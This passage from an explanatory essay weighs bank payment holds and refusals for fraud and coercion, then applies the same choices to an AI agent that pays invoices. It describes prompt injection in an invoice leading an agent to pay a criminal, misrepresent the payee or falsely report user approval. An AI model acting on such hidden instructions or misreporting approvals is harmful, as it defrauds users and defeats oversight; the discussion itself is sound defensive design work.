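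Neither dataset shows what would have happened without the policy. Losses can rise from year to year and still be lower than they would have been without it. But late reporting becomes a weaker explanation for rising losses as time passes. UK Finance says that late reporting alone doesn't explain the increase in 2025. Its later half-year figures, reported by Business Quarter, show APP losses rising again in the first half of 2026, well over a year after the refunds began. The evaluation covers only the first year, so it can't yet show whether the fall in domestic fraud lasted.

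### When protection does harm

Refusing a competent adult's payment is harder to justify than delaying it. A delay gives a deceived customer a chance to find out the truth and then do what she wants. If a customer has heard the bank's evidence and still insists, a refusal overrides her judgement, whether she is still under a scammer's influence or knows something the bank doesn't, such as that the builder she is paying is her cousin.

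The main argument for refusing is that she never chose what will actually happen. She wants to protect her savings, and the payment would give them to a thief. This argument is strong when the bank has good evidence that the payee is a criminal, but weak when it has only an 11% score. The bank also has its own money at stake, which gives it a legitimate interest in the decision but a reason to be too cautious.

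If customers can give up their right to a refund in exchange for making the payment, a scammer could coach his victim to do so.

The Financial Conduct Authority expects banks to prevent foreseeable harm without creating unreasonable barriers, and says they will probably need staff who can answer customers' questions in real time. So far, Frontier Economics has found limited evidence of wider harm from the stronger controls. The extra friction seems to fall mainly on riskier payments and riskier customers, some of whom may be vulnerable.

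Abuse makes it harder to choose between a warning, a delay and a refusal. Suppose a woman whose partner controls her money opens an account he doesn't know about and sends £4,800 there so that she can leave. The new payee and unusually large amount could make the payment look like a scam. If the bank blocks it, her money stays where her partner can reach it.

If she is instead sending him money under threat, the power to hold payments may not apply, because it requires fraud or dishonesty and he may not have deceived anyone. A visible response could also put her in danger, since a partner who reads her phone would see a message that the bank suspects him and might punish her. In the decision rule, that danger weighs against intervening and can outweigh £4,800.

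A quieter response may be safer, as with a panic password that only the bank recognises. In the roofers case described earlier, the branch employee's call led officers to arrest the two men in their van. If the coercer is a partner at home, the bank might let the payment through and speak to the customer later, when she is alone in a branch. The rules allow the bank to notify customers of a hold "in an agreed manner", so she could perhaps agree in advance on a channel that he can't see.

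### Responding to a suspicious agent

A company that suspects an AI agent's session has similar choices. The table uses an agent that pays invoices.

| Response | Example | Cost if the suspicion is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | The agent pays, and the company reviews the record later | Only the reviewer's time |
| Ask the user | The agent asks in the chat whether to pay | A few seconds |
| Confirm through a separate channel | The payment system sends the payee and amount to the user's phone | A minute, or hours if the user is away |
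| Restrict tools | The agent can read invoices and draft payments but not send them | Payments wait while other work continues |
| Pause | The agent stops until somebody has reviewed the session | The whole task waits, possibly half finished |
| Refuse | The agent abandons the task | The user has to do it by hand |

Asking the user to confirm in the same session is easy, but it fails if that session is compromised. A thief who has logged in as the user will answer yes. An agent following an instruction hidden in an invoice also writes the confirmation question, so it might ask, "Shall I pay your usual supplier?" when the account belongs to a criminal, or report that the user has already approved.

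A separate channel avoids this only if the agent cannot write, read or answer the confirmation message. The message should take the payee and amount directly from the payment request, because a summary by the agent could repeat the same deception. If the agent can open the user's email, an emailed code is very weak evidence that the user approved the payment.

Even a well-designed confirmation won't protect a user whom a caller has deceived, because she still believes the payment is legitimate and will approve it on her phone as she did in the chat. She needs facts from outside the scam, such as the age of the receiving account. A user under threat may also approve the payment while her partner watches.

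Frequent confirmations would probably lose their effect, as the messages about losses did by the third task in the banking experiment. Someone who approves 50 harmless actions a day may stop reading the requests. Restricting the agent's tools avoids some of these interruptions. For example, after the agent has read an email from a stranger, the company could block payments to new accounts but let the agent keep sorting invoices.

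The strictest checks should apply to actions that nobody can undo. Suppose there is a 2% chance that an instruction to delete a customer database is malicious. If the company has no backup and would lose £50,000, the expected loss is £1,000, which easily justifies a £20 check by a person. If it could restore the data for £200, the expected loss is £4, which is less than the check would cost.

These checks have to come before the action. In the prompt injection tests described earlier, the agent typically announced a harmful step in one message and took it in the next, so the software has to block the action automatically while a person decides. Companies can also make more actions reversible, for example by backing up files before an agent changes them or holding outgoing payments for an hour. This doesn't work for confidential data once it has left the company, because deleting the original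 email won't remove the recipient's copy.
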